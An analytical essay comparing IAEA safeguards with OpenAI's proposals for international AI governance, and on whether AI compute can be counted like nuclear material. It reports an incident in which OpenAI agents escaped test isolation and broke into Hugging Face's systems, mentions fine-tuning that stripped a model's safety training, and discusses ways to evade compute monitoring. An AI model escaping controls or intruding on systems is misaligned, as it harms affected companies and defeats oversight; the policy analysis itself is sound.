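Baker recounts that Iraq came close to building a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material and inspectors regularly checked what it had declared. He attributes the failure to a system that concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, in Iraq and elsewhere.

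A comprehensive agreement covers material that a state has failed to declare, but on routine inspections the agency's staff could go only to agreed points in declared facilities. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, which required consultations and the state's consent. They also needed to know where to look, and they could not learn that from accounts of declared material.

In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, under which inspectors would check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. In *Safeguards Culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the post-1991 changes the most significant in the system's history because they altered the thinking behind verification as well as the inspectors' daily work.

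### Searching for what a state has not declared

The agency could make some of the changes under its existing agreements. It needed new legal powers for the rest, and in 1997 its Board approved a model Additional Protocol that states could sign.

The wider declaration under a protocol covers uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and the buildings on nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* describes its scope as extending from uranium mining to waste disposal. This information matters because a secret programme needs equipment, engineers and buildings, even if its uranium never appears in any account.

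For complementary access, which China's protocol leaves out, inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. The state can shield commercial secrets or sensitive designs during the visit, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. The agency needs a purpose for the visit, such as resolving an inconsistency or making sure that a nuclear site has no undeclared material, and may not use visits to check every declaration systematically.

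Inspectors can take environmental samples on these visits, as they also do during ordinary inspections. They wipe equipment or walls with very clean cotton cloths, working in pairs so that one person can handle the cloth without touching anything else. Laboratories look for particles of uranium or plutonium about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone has enriched uranium and by how much. Even a government that removed the machines and repainted the building would struggle to remove every particle.

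A particle found in a sample may have arrived on someone's clothes or on imported equipment, so inspectors need to find out where it came from. Sampling also works only if they visit the right building. The protocol allows sampling across a wide area, but only after the Board has approved the method and the agency has consulted the state.

### Comparing three streams of information

The agency evaluates each state as a whole, using three streams of information. The first is what the government reports. The second comes from the agency's own work, including inspections, measurements and samples. The third covers everything else, such as satellite images, trade records, scientific papers, news reports and intelligence from other governments. The first two supply most of the information, but the third can point to a place the government has not declared.

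Krawec argues that cross-checking these streams of information makes the system work. Any one of them can easily mislead by itself. A government can falsify its reports, inspectors see only the places they visit, and a foreign intelligence service may be wrong or have its own motives. It is much harder to make a false declaration agree with laboratory results, satellite images and another country's export records.

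Some of this comparison is routine. When one country reports shipping nuclear material to another, the agency looks for a matching receipt and asks about any that are missing. Other evidence needs more judgement. An agency database collects open sources automatically and updates twice a day, but analysts still have to read the entries and discard the irrelevant ones.

To decide what to look for, a team of specialists works out how each state could get one significant quantity. In one example from the IAEA, a state takes declared spent fuel, separates the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and turns it into metal at a secret site. Seals and fuel counts could expose the first step and environmental samples could expose the second, but the third might show up only in purchases or satellite images. The team considers what the state is technically able to do and does not try to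 judge its intentions.

The results guide the following year's inspections and the conclusion the agency publishes about each state. The agency can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if it finds no sign of diversion, of secret production at declared plants, or of undeclared material anywhere in the country. Morocco met this standard for the first time in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

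Lyman worried that searching for secret plants would draw effort away from accounting for material at declared ones, especially as the agency can inspect less often once it has reached this conclusion. The IAEA (2014) responded to such concerns by promising that accountancy would "remain at the core" of safeguards. The two methods depend on each other, because a secret plant is of little use without nuclear material, and the easiest source may be a declared plant with poor accounts.

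Baker found no known major failure of the full system in countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. That is encouraging, though an undetected secret programme would not appear in that record. Detection can also come very late. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) listed three places where Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities. The agency believed the places had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

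## Which IAEA functions does OpenAI want for AI?

OpenAI asked for inspectors like the IAEA's in May 2023 and has not clearly done so since. In 2026 its executives have named the agency as a model several times, but they have mostly asked for common standards, expert analysis and incident reporting. They have also begun to ask for a way to slow the whole AI industry, a power the IAEA does not have over the nuclear industry.

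### An authority that could inspect and restrict

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) contains the company's most demanding version of the IAEA comparison. Altman wrote it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even a system that could match people at most kinds of work.

The three proposed an international authority for every project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a model and set its level of security. The three hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the idea workable.

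The 2023 authority would have been stronger than the IAEA in two respects. It would have supervised developers directly, whereas the IAEA makes its agreements with governments. It could also have held back a deployment, which would have made it closer to a national licensing office. The IAEA has no say over how a state runs a reactor unless the agency supports the project.

Altman and his co-authors left out other parts of the IAEA's work. They expected superintelligence to bring enormous benefits but did not propose that the authority distribute them. They wanted it to focus on existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and to leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

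They also suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that such an agency might one day impose, and that individual countries could then put those rules into effect. A modest proposal in 2026 could therefore be an early step towards such an agency or a substitute for it.

The post exempted weaker models from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", which implies that its authors considered them suitable for the strongest models. Less than a week earlier, Altman had told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI projects, with the power to revoke licences.

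OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, with the new organisation backing the agreement. It returned to the question of pace in November 2025 in *AI progress and recommendations*. There it suggested that frontier developers agree on shared safety principles, and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors.

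### Coordination, standards and slowing down

Altman revived the IAEA comparison at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the world might need something like the agency to coordinate on AI, and that it would have to respond quickly to changing circumstances.

The IAEA is an odd model for a body that needs to act quickly. Its reform of inspections after the Gulf War took four years to produce a model protocol, which states could decline to sign. The agency works faster in emergencies, when it passes a government's report of an accident on to other countries. If Altman had that role in mind, he was asking for a body that issues warnings, which needs far less authority than one that carries out inspections.

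Lehane's remarks in May suggested that OpenAI wanted safety standards and a network of testing offices. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a company plan calling for a body with a more ambitious purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences would have time to catch up.

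The IAEA has no equivalent function. It checks whether states comply with limits they have accepted in treaties, but it cannot set or tighten those limits, which governments negotiate among themselves.

The Decoder thought the demand fit poorly with the plan's other goals, which included building an automated AI researcher. Such a system would speed up the work that the body was supposed to slow. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a company that slows down alone only loses ground to its rivals, so it needs a common arrangement first. But that answer holds only if someone can enforce the arrangement.

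OpenAI's proposals for the United States, also published in June, included little enforcement. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the company argued that the US government was well placed to shape global governance because it had classified intelligence, weapons expertise, secure computing facilities and foreign partners. CAISI, the government's testing office, would have to evaluate the most capable models, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, its role was to recommend remedies and "not to approve or block deployments". That limit would make it hard for the US government to offer an international body the power to approve or block them.

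OpenAI described something closer to the IAEA's checking role in a separate post that month, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. It said it had helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into detailed criteria for assessing AI systems. Third parties would use these criteria to check models and data centres. National institutes would share methods and accept each other's evidence, and governments would have trusted channels for passing on findings about risks.

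OpenAI also listed what a published evaluation should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools it could use, how the testers drew out its abilities and how they validated the results. An institute in Tokyo needs these details to judge whether a test in London measured the same thing as its own.

Third-party assessors could do some of the work of inspectors, but they would probably depend on the developer for access and perhaps for their fees. They would also examine only the systems the developer showed them, so they could miss a secret project, as the IAEA's inspectors did in Iraq.

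On 17 June, Altman raised the idea of an international forum at a lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) describes a forum, possibly under US leadership, that could set global standards. After the lunch, Lehane told reporters that he had seen a "coalescing" among the countries.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked the leaders for a US-led standards body that would work with "the international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a seat for China, which Lehane had suggested five weeks earlier. The two companies agreed on American leadership and standards, but an IAEA-like body that included only allies could not reassure the US government about what Chinese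 laboratories were doing. It could still save developers from conflicting rules.

### Technology for those who follow the rules

Altman gave the forum more functions in a Financial Times article of 1 July. As SiliconANGLE reported, it would set standards, provide impartial expert analysis of AI's capabilities and dangers, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent experts would take part. Altman wanted the forum to act as a check on developers, including the commercial pressure on them to race.

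The offer of technology in return for compliance resembles the NPT bargain and the original plan for the IAEA to supply nuclear material to approved projects. Among OpenAI's 2026 statements about an international body, this one comes closest to the half of the IAEA's work that promotes nuclear technology.

The bargain would work differently in AI, because private companies own the leading American models and already sell access to them. OpenAI would have to follow the forum's rules and would also supply the reward for obeying them. A wide membership would bring it more customers, so it would have a commercial reason to prefer rules that many countries could meet.

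A supplier of AI could also withdraw the reward more easily, which gives an AI forum a sanction that the NPT's founders did not have. A foreign government cannot switch off a reactor that a country has already built. A company that runs a model on its own servers can end a customer's access within minutes, although it loses that control if it releases the weights.

Other governments may find that sanction alarming. SiliconANGLE reported that in June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models. A government could follow every rule of a US-led forum and still lose access through a similar order, so it would want a guarantee from Washington as well as from the companies.

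The offer would also be worth less if a country could ignore the rules and buy from a developer outside the forum. Nuclear exporters faced this problem in the 1970s and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales. China joined in 2004. An AI forum without China would leave a large supplier free to sell on easier terms.

The most serious gap is how to decide who is following the rules. Under the NPT, the IAEA's safeguards provide evidence of compliance. SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question in Altman's plan, because outsiders see little of how developers train models inside data centres. Without a way to check, the forum would have to accept its members' word or let the United States judge them.

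### Standards that are not licences

In July, an incident gave OpenAI a more urgent reason to discuss rules. During an internal cybersecurity test, its agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory safety requirements in the United States. According to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), it argued that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

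OpenAI proposed a looser arrangement for the rest of the world. In a policy post by Lehane, it promised to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk, keeping humans in control, and deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Under that wording, each country could write its own rules, as long as they work together.

OpenAI would also develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers, whether or not governments supported the effort. Six days later, it said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were modeling it on a US financial regulator that oversees brokers.

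That description fits the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers to belong, and a government commission supervises it. An AI body could copy this structure without government support, but developers could then leave if they disliked a decision.

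OpenAI set out its international plan on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. One of its headings reads "The United States should lead". Constantin (2026) described the plan in detail in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. CAISI and national industry bodies would organise the work, building on AI safety institutes in ten other countries. Those countries include India, Kenya and the United Kingdom but not China, although OpenAI said the standards should not favour particular countries.

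The standards could cover three subjects:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research inside a company AI systems carry out by themselves
- how humans should oversee automated research, and which processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

In September 2026, OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and national governments would decide whether and how to put them into law. In 2023, by contrast, the company had wanted an international authority that could restrict deployment.

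The incident-reporting plan resembles something the IAEA already does. Since 1990, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a smaller organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have used a common scale to rate nuclear events from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. The scale lets governments and journalists in other countries quickly see how serious an event is, and it doesn't require inspectors.

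An AI scale would be harder to write. Nuclear officials can compare events partly by the radiation released, while an AI agent that breaks into a company may do little damage and still reveal a serious loss of control. An OpenAI official told Axios that the standards should cover incidents in pre-deployment tests as well as in the real world (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). The Hugging Face break-in began as a test, so a system that counted only released products would have missed it.

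Two days later, Altman spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He called for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of infrastructure. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.

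"Verification" was a stronger word than any in the published description of the standards. A country can verify compliance only if it can see evidence beyond what the developer or the other government chooses to show it. Altman did not ask for an inspectorate, and governments might do the checking through their own institutes. But a standard they could verify would need binding rules on access to such evidence.

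He also told the Council that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Many licensing systems also put the burden of proof on the applicant, but they name an official who decides whether the case is strong enough.

### A limit on capability

In October, OpenAI turned from incidents to the pace of AI development. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it promised proposals for "pacing the frontier" that would combine agreements among developers with government measures to change incentives, make monitoring easier and encourage countries to work together.

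On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* in OpenAI's name. They argued that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. In a commentary on the paper, Downes (2026) quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart the technology becomes, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold.

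Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman wanted AI developers to agree on these limits. This revives the 2023 post's proposal to cap AI's growth through an agreement backed by a new international organisation.

The post refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a measure of progress. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity has the advantage that developers can calculate it. But a model can predict text well without being dangerous in any particular way, so a threshold would still need evidence about what the model can do.

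Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits. He is right that an evolving limit doesn't restrain companies if they can raise it whenever they like. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more substantial, but its effect depends on who judges the demonstration. Developers would be regulating themselves if they judged each other, while judgment by a government office would create an approval requirement, which OpenAI had ruled out in September for its international standards.

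### The statements side by side

The table compares the main statements with six of the IAEA's functions. "Partly" means OpenAI asked for a weaker or less definite version of the function, and a dash means no request for it is on record.

| Statement | Standards | Expert analysis | Incident reporting | Sharing of benefits | Inspection | Referral of breaches | Powers the IAEA lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
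| Superintelligence post, May 2023 | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | — | Restrict deployment |
| Altman in New Delhi, February 2026 | — | — | Partly | — | — | — | — |
| Lehane's briefing, May | Yes | Partly | — | — | — | — | — |
| Company plan, June | — | — | — | — | — | — | Slow frontier development |
| Shared-standards post, June | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Partly, by third parties | — | — |
| G7 lunch, 17 June | Yes | — | — | — | — | — | — |
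| Financial Times article, 1 July | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | — | — | — |
| Standards proposal, 21 September | Yes | Partly | Yes | — | — | — | — |
| Altman at the UN, 23 September | Yes | Partly | Yes | — | Partly, through verification | — | — |
| Capability-limits post, 30 November | Yes | — | — | — | — | — | Limit capability |

The referrals column is empty because the IAEA's Board refers states that have broken an agreement, and under the September design a government that ignored OpenAI's proposed standards would not have broken one.

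The powers in the last column are harder to reconcile with that design. OpenAI has asked for stronger restraint on AI development since June, but it has described weaker international institutions than it did in 2023. An agreement to slow down gives every participant a reason to cheat, because the one that secretly continues gains the most, so it needs more checking than a shared testing method does.

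### How aviation and finance do it

The September proposal cited aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. Altman had named both alongside the IAEA in July. Microsoft had already published a book on governing AI with chapters on the aviation, nuclear and financial institutions, the CERN physics laboratory and the UN's climate panel.

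The aviation model is based on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO has 193 member states. Its governing council adopts standards for matters such as pilot training, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation, and each government puts them into its own law. A state may depart from most standards, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members.

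ICAO also audits its member governments, checking whether each has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. Its auditors do not certify aircraft, and ICAO cannot ground an airline. The findings still matter because the convention obliges countries to recognise each other's certificates only if those certificates meet the minimum standards.

When ICAO publicly flags a country's aviation oversight, national governments impose any penalties, as they did with Thailand in 2015. ICAO flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight that June. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered the country's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, after Thailand reformed its regulator and recertified airlines.

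Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also used aviation as an example, but SiliconANGLE reported that he wants rules closer to the FAA's. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and can ground unsafe planes, while ICAO leaves such decisions to national regulators. Altman and Amodei can therefore both praise aviation while asking for very different powers over new AI models.

The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the global financial crisis. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. Financial stability has no equivalent of the Chicago Convention, and the board's charter creates no legal obligations. Members promise to apply international financial standards and let other members review how well they have done so, and the board publishes the reviews.

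The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works in a similar way. Its members agree on how much capital a bank should hold against losses, and national regulators then write the binding rules. In 2014 the committee judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant" with parts of its standard. The review showed banks and other regulators where the European rules were weaker, but it could not force the EU to change them. The EU kept some of the weaker rules for years and faced no penalty.

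Some financial standards have more force, even without a treaty. Brookings points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publicly lists countries with serious failings, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business with them. Brookings wants any AI standards to come with comparable enforcement.

### The closest match

OpenAI's September design most resembles the financial-stability model. The design is not based on a treaty, lets each government decide what becomes law, and starts from a network of official bodies that are already in contact. The IAEA's safety standards are also fairly similar, since a state with its own reactors can treat them as advice, but the agency's safeguards system has almost nothing in common with the design.

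The resemblance to finance is limited. Members of the Financial Stability Board promise to let others review them, but OpenAI's three subjects for standards cover what happens inside AI companies, not how governments would check each other's supervision. The verification Altman called for at the UN would help fill that gap if governments agreed to share the evidence.

Governments could add two practices from aviation while keeping most of their national authority. They could promise to declare where their rules depart from the common standards, and let foreign auditors examine their AI safety institutes. Auditors would check whether an institute had skilled staff, access to unreleased models and the power to demand information. They would not need to see a model's weights, which makes the audits less threatening to developers. Each country could then decide whether to admit AI services from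 a place whose institute had failed its audit.

A US-led body might find the second addition uncomfortable. ICAO audits the United States as well as Thailand, and auditors who asked the same questions of CAISI would have found that it could not block a release.

### A retreat or a first step

There is a good case that OpenAI has retreated from binding oversight. In 2023 no government was close to creating an international AI authority, so the company risked little by asking for one. By the summer of 2026, heads of government were discussing AI rules with its chief executive, and its proposals had become less burdensome for the company. Common standards would spare it the expense of meeting different rules in every country. American leadership would put its home government in charge of the work, and without licences the company would decide when to release its systems.

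Brookings argues that developers would prefer to limit the process to technical matters, because governments would then seem to be acting while the companies' conduct stayed unregulated. It wants governments and civil society to take part, and companies to have obligations in how they treat competitors and customers. Google and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, are among its donors, though Brookings says donations do not influence its findings.

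OpenAI can reply that it is following the route it described in 2023, with voluntary rules first and then national laws. The September call for mandatory American requirements fits that sequence. Governments also need shared definitions before they can write a useful treaty. Inspectors could not enforce a limit on automated research until countries had agreed how to measure that research. An incident scale would also give countries some experience exchanging sensitive information.

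Politics also favours starting with a modest proposal. The White House opposes global governance of AI, so a proposal for an authority that could stop an American company from releasing a model would have had little chance. A standard that leaves adoption to each government might at least be considered. The IAEA also began with limited powers in 1957 and gained its most intrusive ones only after the NPT and the discoveries in Iraq.

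That history only partly supports the first-step argument. States strengthened the IAEA because a treaty gave inspectors a commitment to check, and because the agency's failure in Iraq was too obvious to ignore. The financial standards bodies have existed for decades without acquiring their own inspectors. An AI network that begins with voluntary standards could just as easily keep them voluntary.

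The June blueprint is the best evidence for the retreat. In it, OpenAI set out what it wanted from domestic law, so resistance to global governance cannot explain why it opposed letting CAISI block a release. OpenAI had room to ask for more, since the administration had been considering a mandatory review of new models only a month earlier and Amodei was arguing for a regulator more like the FAA.

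OpenAI's position has since changed, at least on mandatory national rules and the need for limits. Its promised proposals for pacing frontier AI development will be a better test of whether it wants real oversight than another comparison with the IAEA. The September standards will look like preparation for such oversight if OpenAI accepts that an outside body may stop it from passing a capability threshold. If developers keep that decision, OpenAI will have dropped the central power it proposed in 2023.

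## Can anything in AI be counted like nuclear material?

Inspectors could count a developer's AI chips and work out how much training it can do. They could not count AI models the way they count plutonium, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. The number of chips needed for a given capability also falls every year, while the IAEA has used the same measure, 8 kg of plutonium, for decades.

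### Software against matter

Afina and Lewis (2023) set out the standard objection to an AI version of the IAEA in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, soon after OpenAI first asked for such a body. Safeguards work because a bomb needs scarce materials that leave measurable traces. AI is mostly software and has uses throughout society, so Afina and Lewis concluded that the IAEA's verification methods would not work on it.

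AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar argument about excludability, or how easily a supplier can keep others from getting something. Plutonium is highly excludable. The article describes compute, the nearest equivalent in AI, as a poor substitute because smugglers move chips across borders, rivals learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

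The usual reply is that only the finished model is intangible. Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that training a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. Belfield compares training to uranium enrichment. In both cases, an operator runs thousands of specialised machines for a long time, and an authority that knows about the work can step in before the dangerous product exists.

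The comparison with uranium enrichment is useful, but AI chips are more like the centrifuges than the uranium. Nuclear accounting tracks the material that passes through the centrifuges. Nothing scarce passes through AI chips, so an AI inspectorate would have to mainly track the chips themselves.

Those machines come from very few suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls items that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and Belfield says each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

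AI Frontiers accepts these facts but expects the concentration to be temporary, since Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Belfield thinks it will last, because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build. China already has its own supplier, Huawei. According to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's Ascend chips. The group estimated that it has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. A registry that covered only American and allied suppliers would miss Huawei's chips, though for now that gap would be modest.

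Belfield's figures also show only where new chips come from. A registry kept by a few manufacturers could record each chip as it left the factory, but it would not locate the millions already sold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than existing ones. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

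### The chips behind one training run

Governments have mostly expressed their limits as a number of operations, the calculations a chip performs. Belfield describes 10^26 operations as the level that had become standard for extra scrutiny. To work out how many chips that takes, an inspector would also need the speed of each chip. A plausible figure is 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Chips in a large cluster run below their maximum because they spend time waiting for data.

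10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations a second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore do the training with 29,000 chips in 100 days, or with 7,900 chips in a year.

Such a cluster, with 29,000 chips, is large but would be less than 2% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI then had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. At the same power per chip, the cluster would need about 32 megawatts, as much as 25,000 American homes use.

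Finding them among the world's chips would be harder. The global stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Inspectors who counted that stock to within 1%, the error the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, could still miss 150,000 chips, enough for five such training runs at once. They should be able to do better than 1%, because chips are separate, numbered objects, like fuel assemblies at a power reactor.

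Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. An inspectorate could cover most of the total by dealing with these five companies. But the other 29% was more than four million H100-equivalents, about 150 times the amount needed in the example.

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not reveal that a developer had used declared chips for a forbidden training run, because none would be missing afterward. Nuclear accountants do not have this problem, since theft reduces the amount of plutonium in the store. The developer has diverted computing time, so an inspector would have to account for chip-days as well as chips.

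### A threshold that drifts

Training methods keep improving, so a developer can reach last year's capability with less compute. If efficiency triples each year, the 29,000 chips in the example fall to about 9,700 after one year and about 3,200 after two. By contrast, physics limits how far a weapon designer can go below the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast efficiency is improving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of running AI models improves about threefold a year, based on falling prices after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Estimates for training are similar over a longer period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012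 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7 times a year.

More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes the training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, which older studies mostly missed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute later developers need to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. The table applies these rates to the 100-day run.

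| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2×, the low end of Epoch AI's range | 14,500 | 7,200 |
| 3×, as in *The Price of Progress* | 9,700 | 3,200 |
| 10×, Epoch AI's best guess | 2,900 | 290 |
| 60×, MIRI's estimate for catching up | 480 | 8 |

The table's lower rows probably make small clusters look more alarming than they are. Many of the best innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In experiments described by Epoch AI, switching from an older type of neural network to a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 for a tiny run and by a factor of 26 for a run 30 times larger. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports that researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain over 2012–2023, and that all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on scale. If that pattern continues, someone with a few hundred chips would benefit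 much less than the table implies.

This evidence is encouraging for anyone who wants to count chips, but it is limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, a thousandth of the threshold in the example. Epoch AI also suspects that better training data explains much of the recent progress, and good data might help small runs too.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest a standing panel of experts to reset the drifting threshold. The panel would lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute. They note that the European Commission can already revise the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament. An international body would find this harder, since each reduction would bring more of its members' companies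 under the rules.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Belfield describes one that rises, so that it always covers just the few largest models. That suits a body concerned with the frontier, where Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Barnett wants a threshold that falls, because a capability that is dangerous at 10^26 operations is just as dangerous when someone can reach it with 10^25.

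A pause in training would not stop the drift if companies kept installing chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that stops training and a rival, six months behind, that secretly breaks the pause. If compute doubles every six months, the rival needs a year to catch up if it cheats from the start, but less than six months if it waits two years first. The figures come from an illustrative scenario. The catch-up time shrinks because the rival has more chips each month and the same distance to cover. The time nuclear inspectors have to detect cheating is steadier, because turning plutonium into bomb parts takes about as long this year as it did last year.

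### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also split the 29,000 chips among 29 buildings, each with a thousand chips and a power supply of little more than a megawatt. None of the buildings would look like a frontier data centre. This is like stealing plutonium by taking 80 g from each of 100 containers.

Communication is the obstacle to training one model across several cities. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and links between cities are much slower than cables within a building. Engineers are finding ways to reduce how much data the chips exchange, and Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on this.

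Barnett suggests that governments could cap the total memory of any unmonitored cluster, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. Monitoring smaller clusters would cover universities and ordinary businesses, and a competent state might disguise the traffic.

Some proposed limits are far too high to matter here. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 operations a second as a figure regulators often cite for a cluster's capacity. The 29,000 chips have a combined theoretical maximum of about 3 × 10^19, so they could all be in one building without exceeding that limit. A cluster just below the limit could finish the 10^26 run in about a month.

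### Compute spent after training

Most thresholds count the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it, which is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing legal thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. Leaving out inference made sense when a model gave one quick answer to each question. Newer models can reason for a long time, or try many solutions and pick the best, so their abilities depend partly on how much compute the user gives them.

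A developer could exploit this by training a smaller model and running it for longer. *Beyond Training* suggests that, with enough inference, 10^24 operations of training might produce a capability that would otherwise take 10^26. In the example, 290 chips could then do the training. But the inference might still require a large cluster, and Barnett points out that a regime for monitoring training would already cover such clusters.

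Even within training, regulators can count the wrong part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training, the first stage and once by far the largest, as a measure that became misleading as later stages grew in importance. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because it concentrated on the later stages with a smaller model. Ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

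Fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further on new examples, takes even less compute, typically under 1% of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, without having the model's weights, and no plausible count of chips would detect so little training.

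### Copies, distillation and open weights

The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone who steals the weights can therefore use the model without the cluster that trained it.

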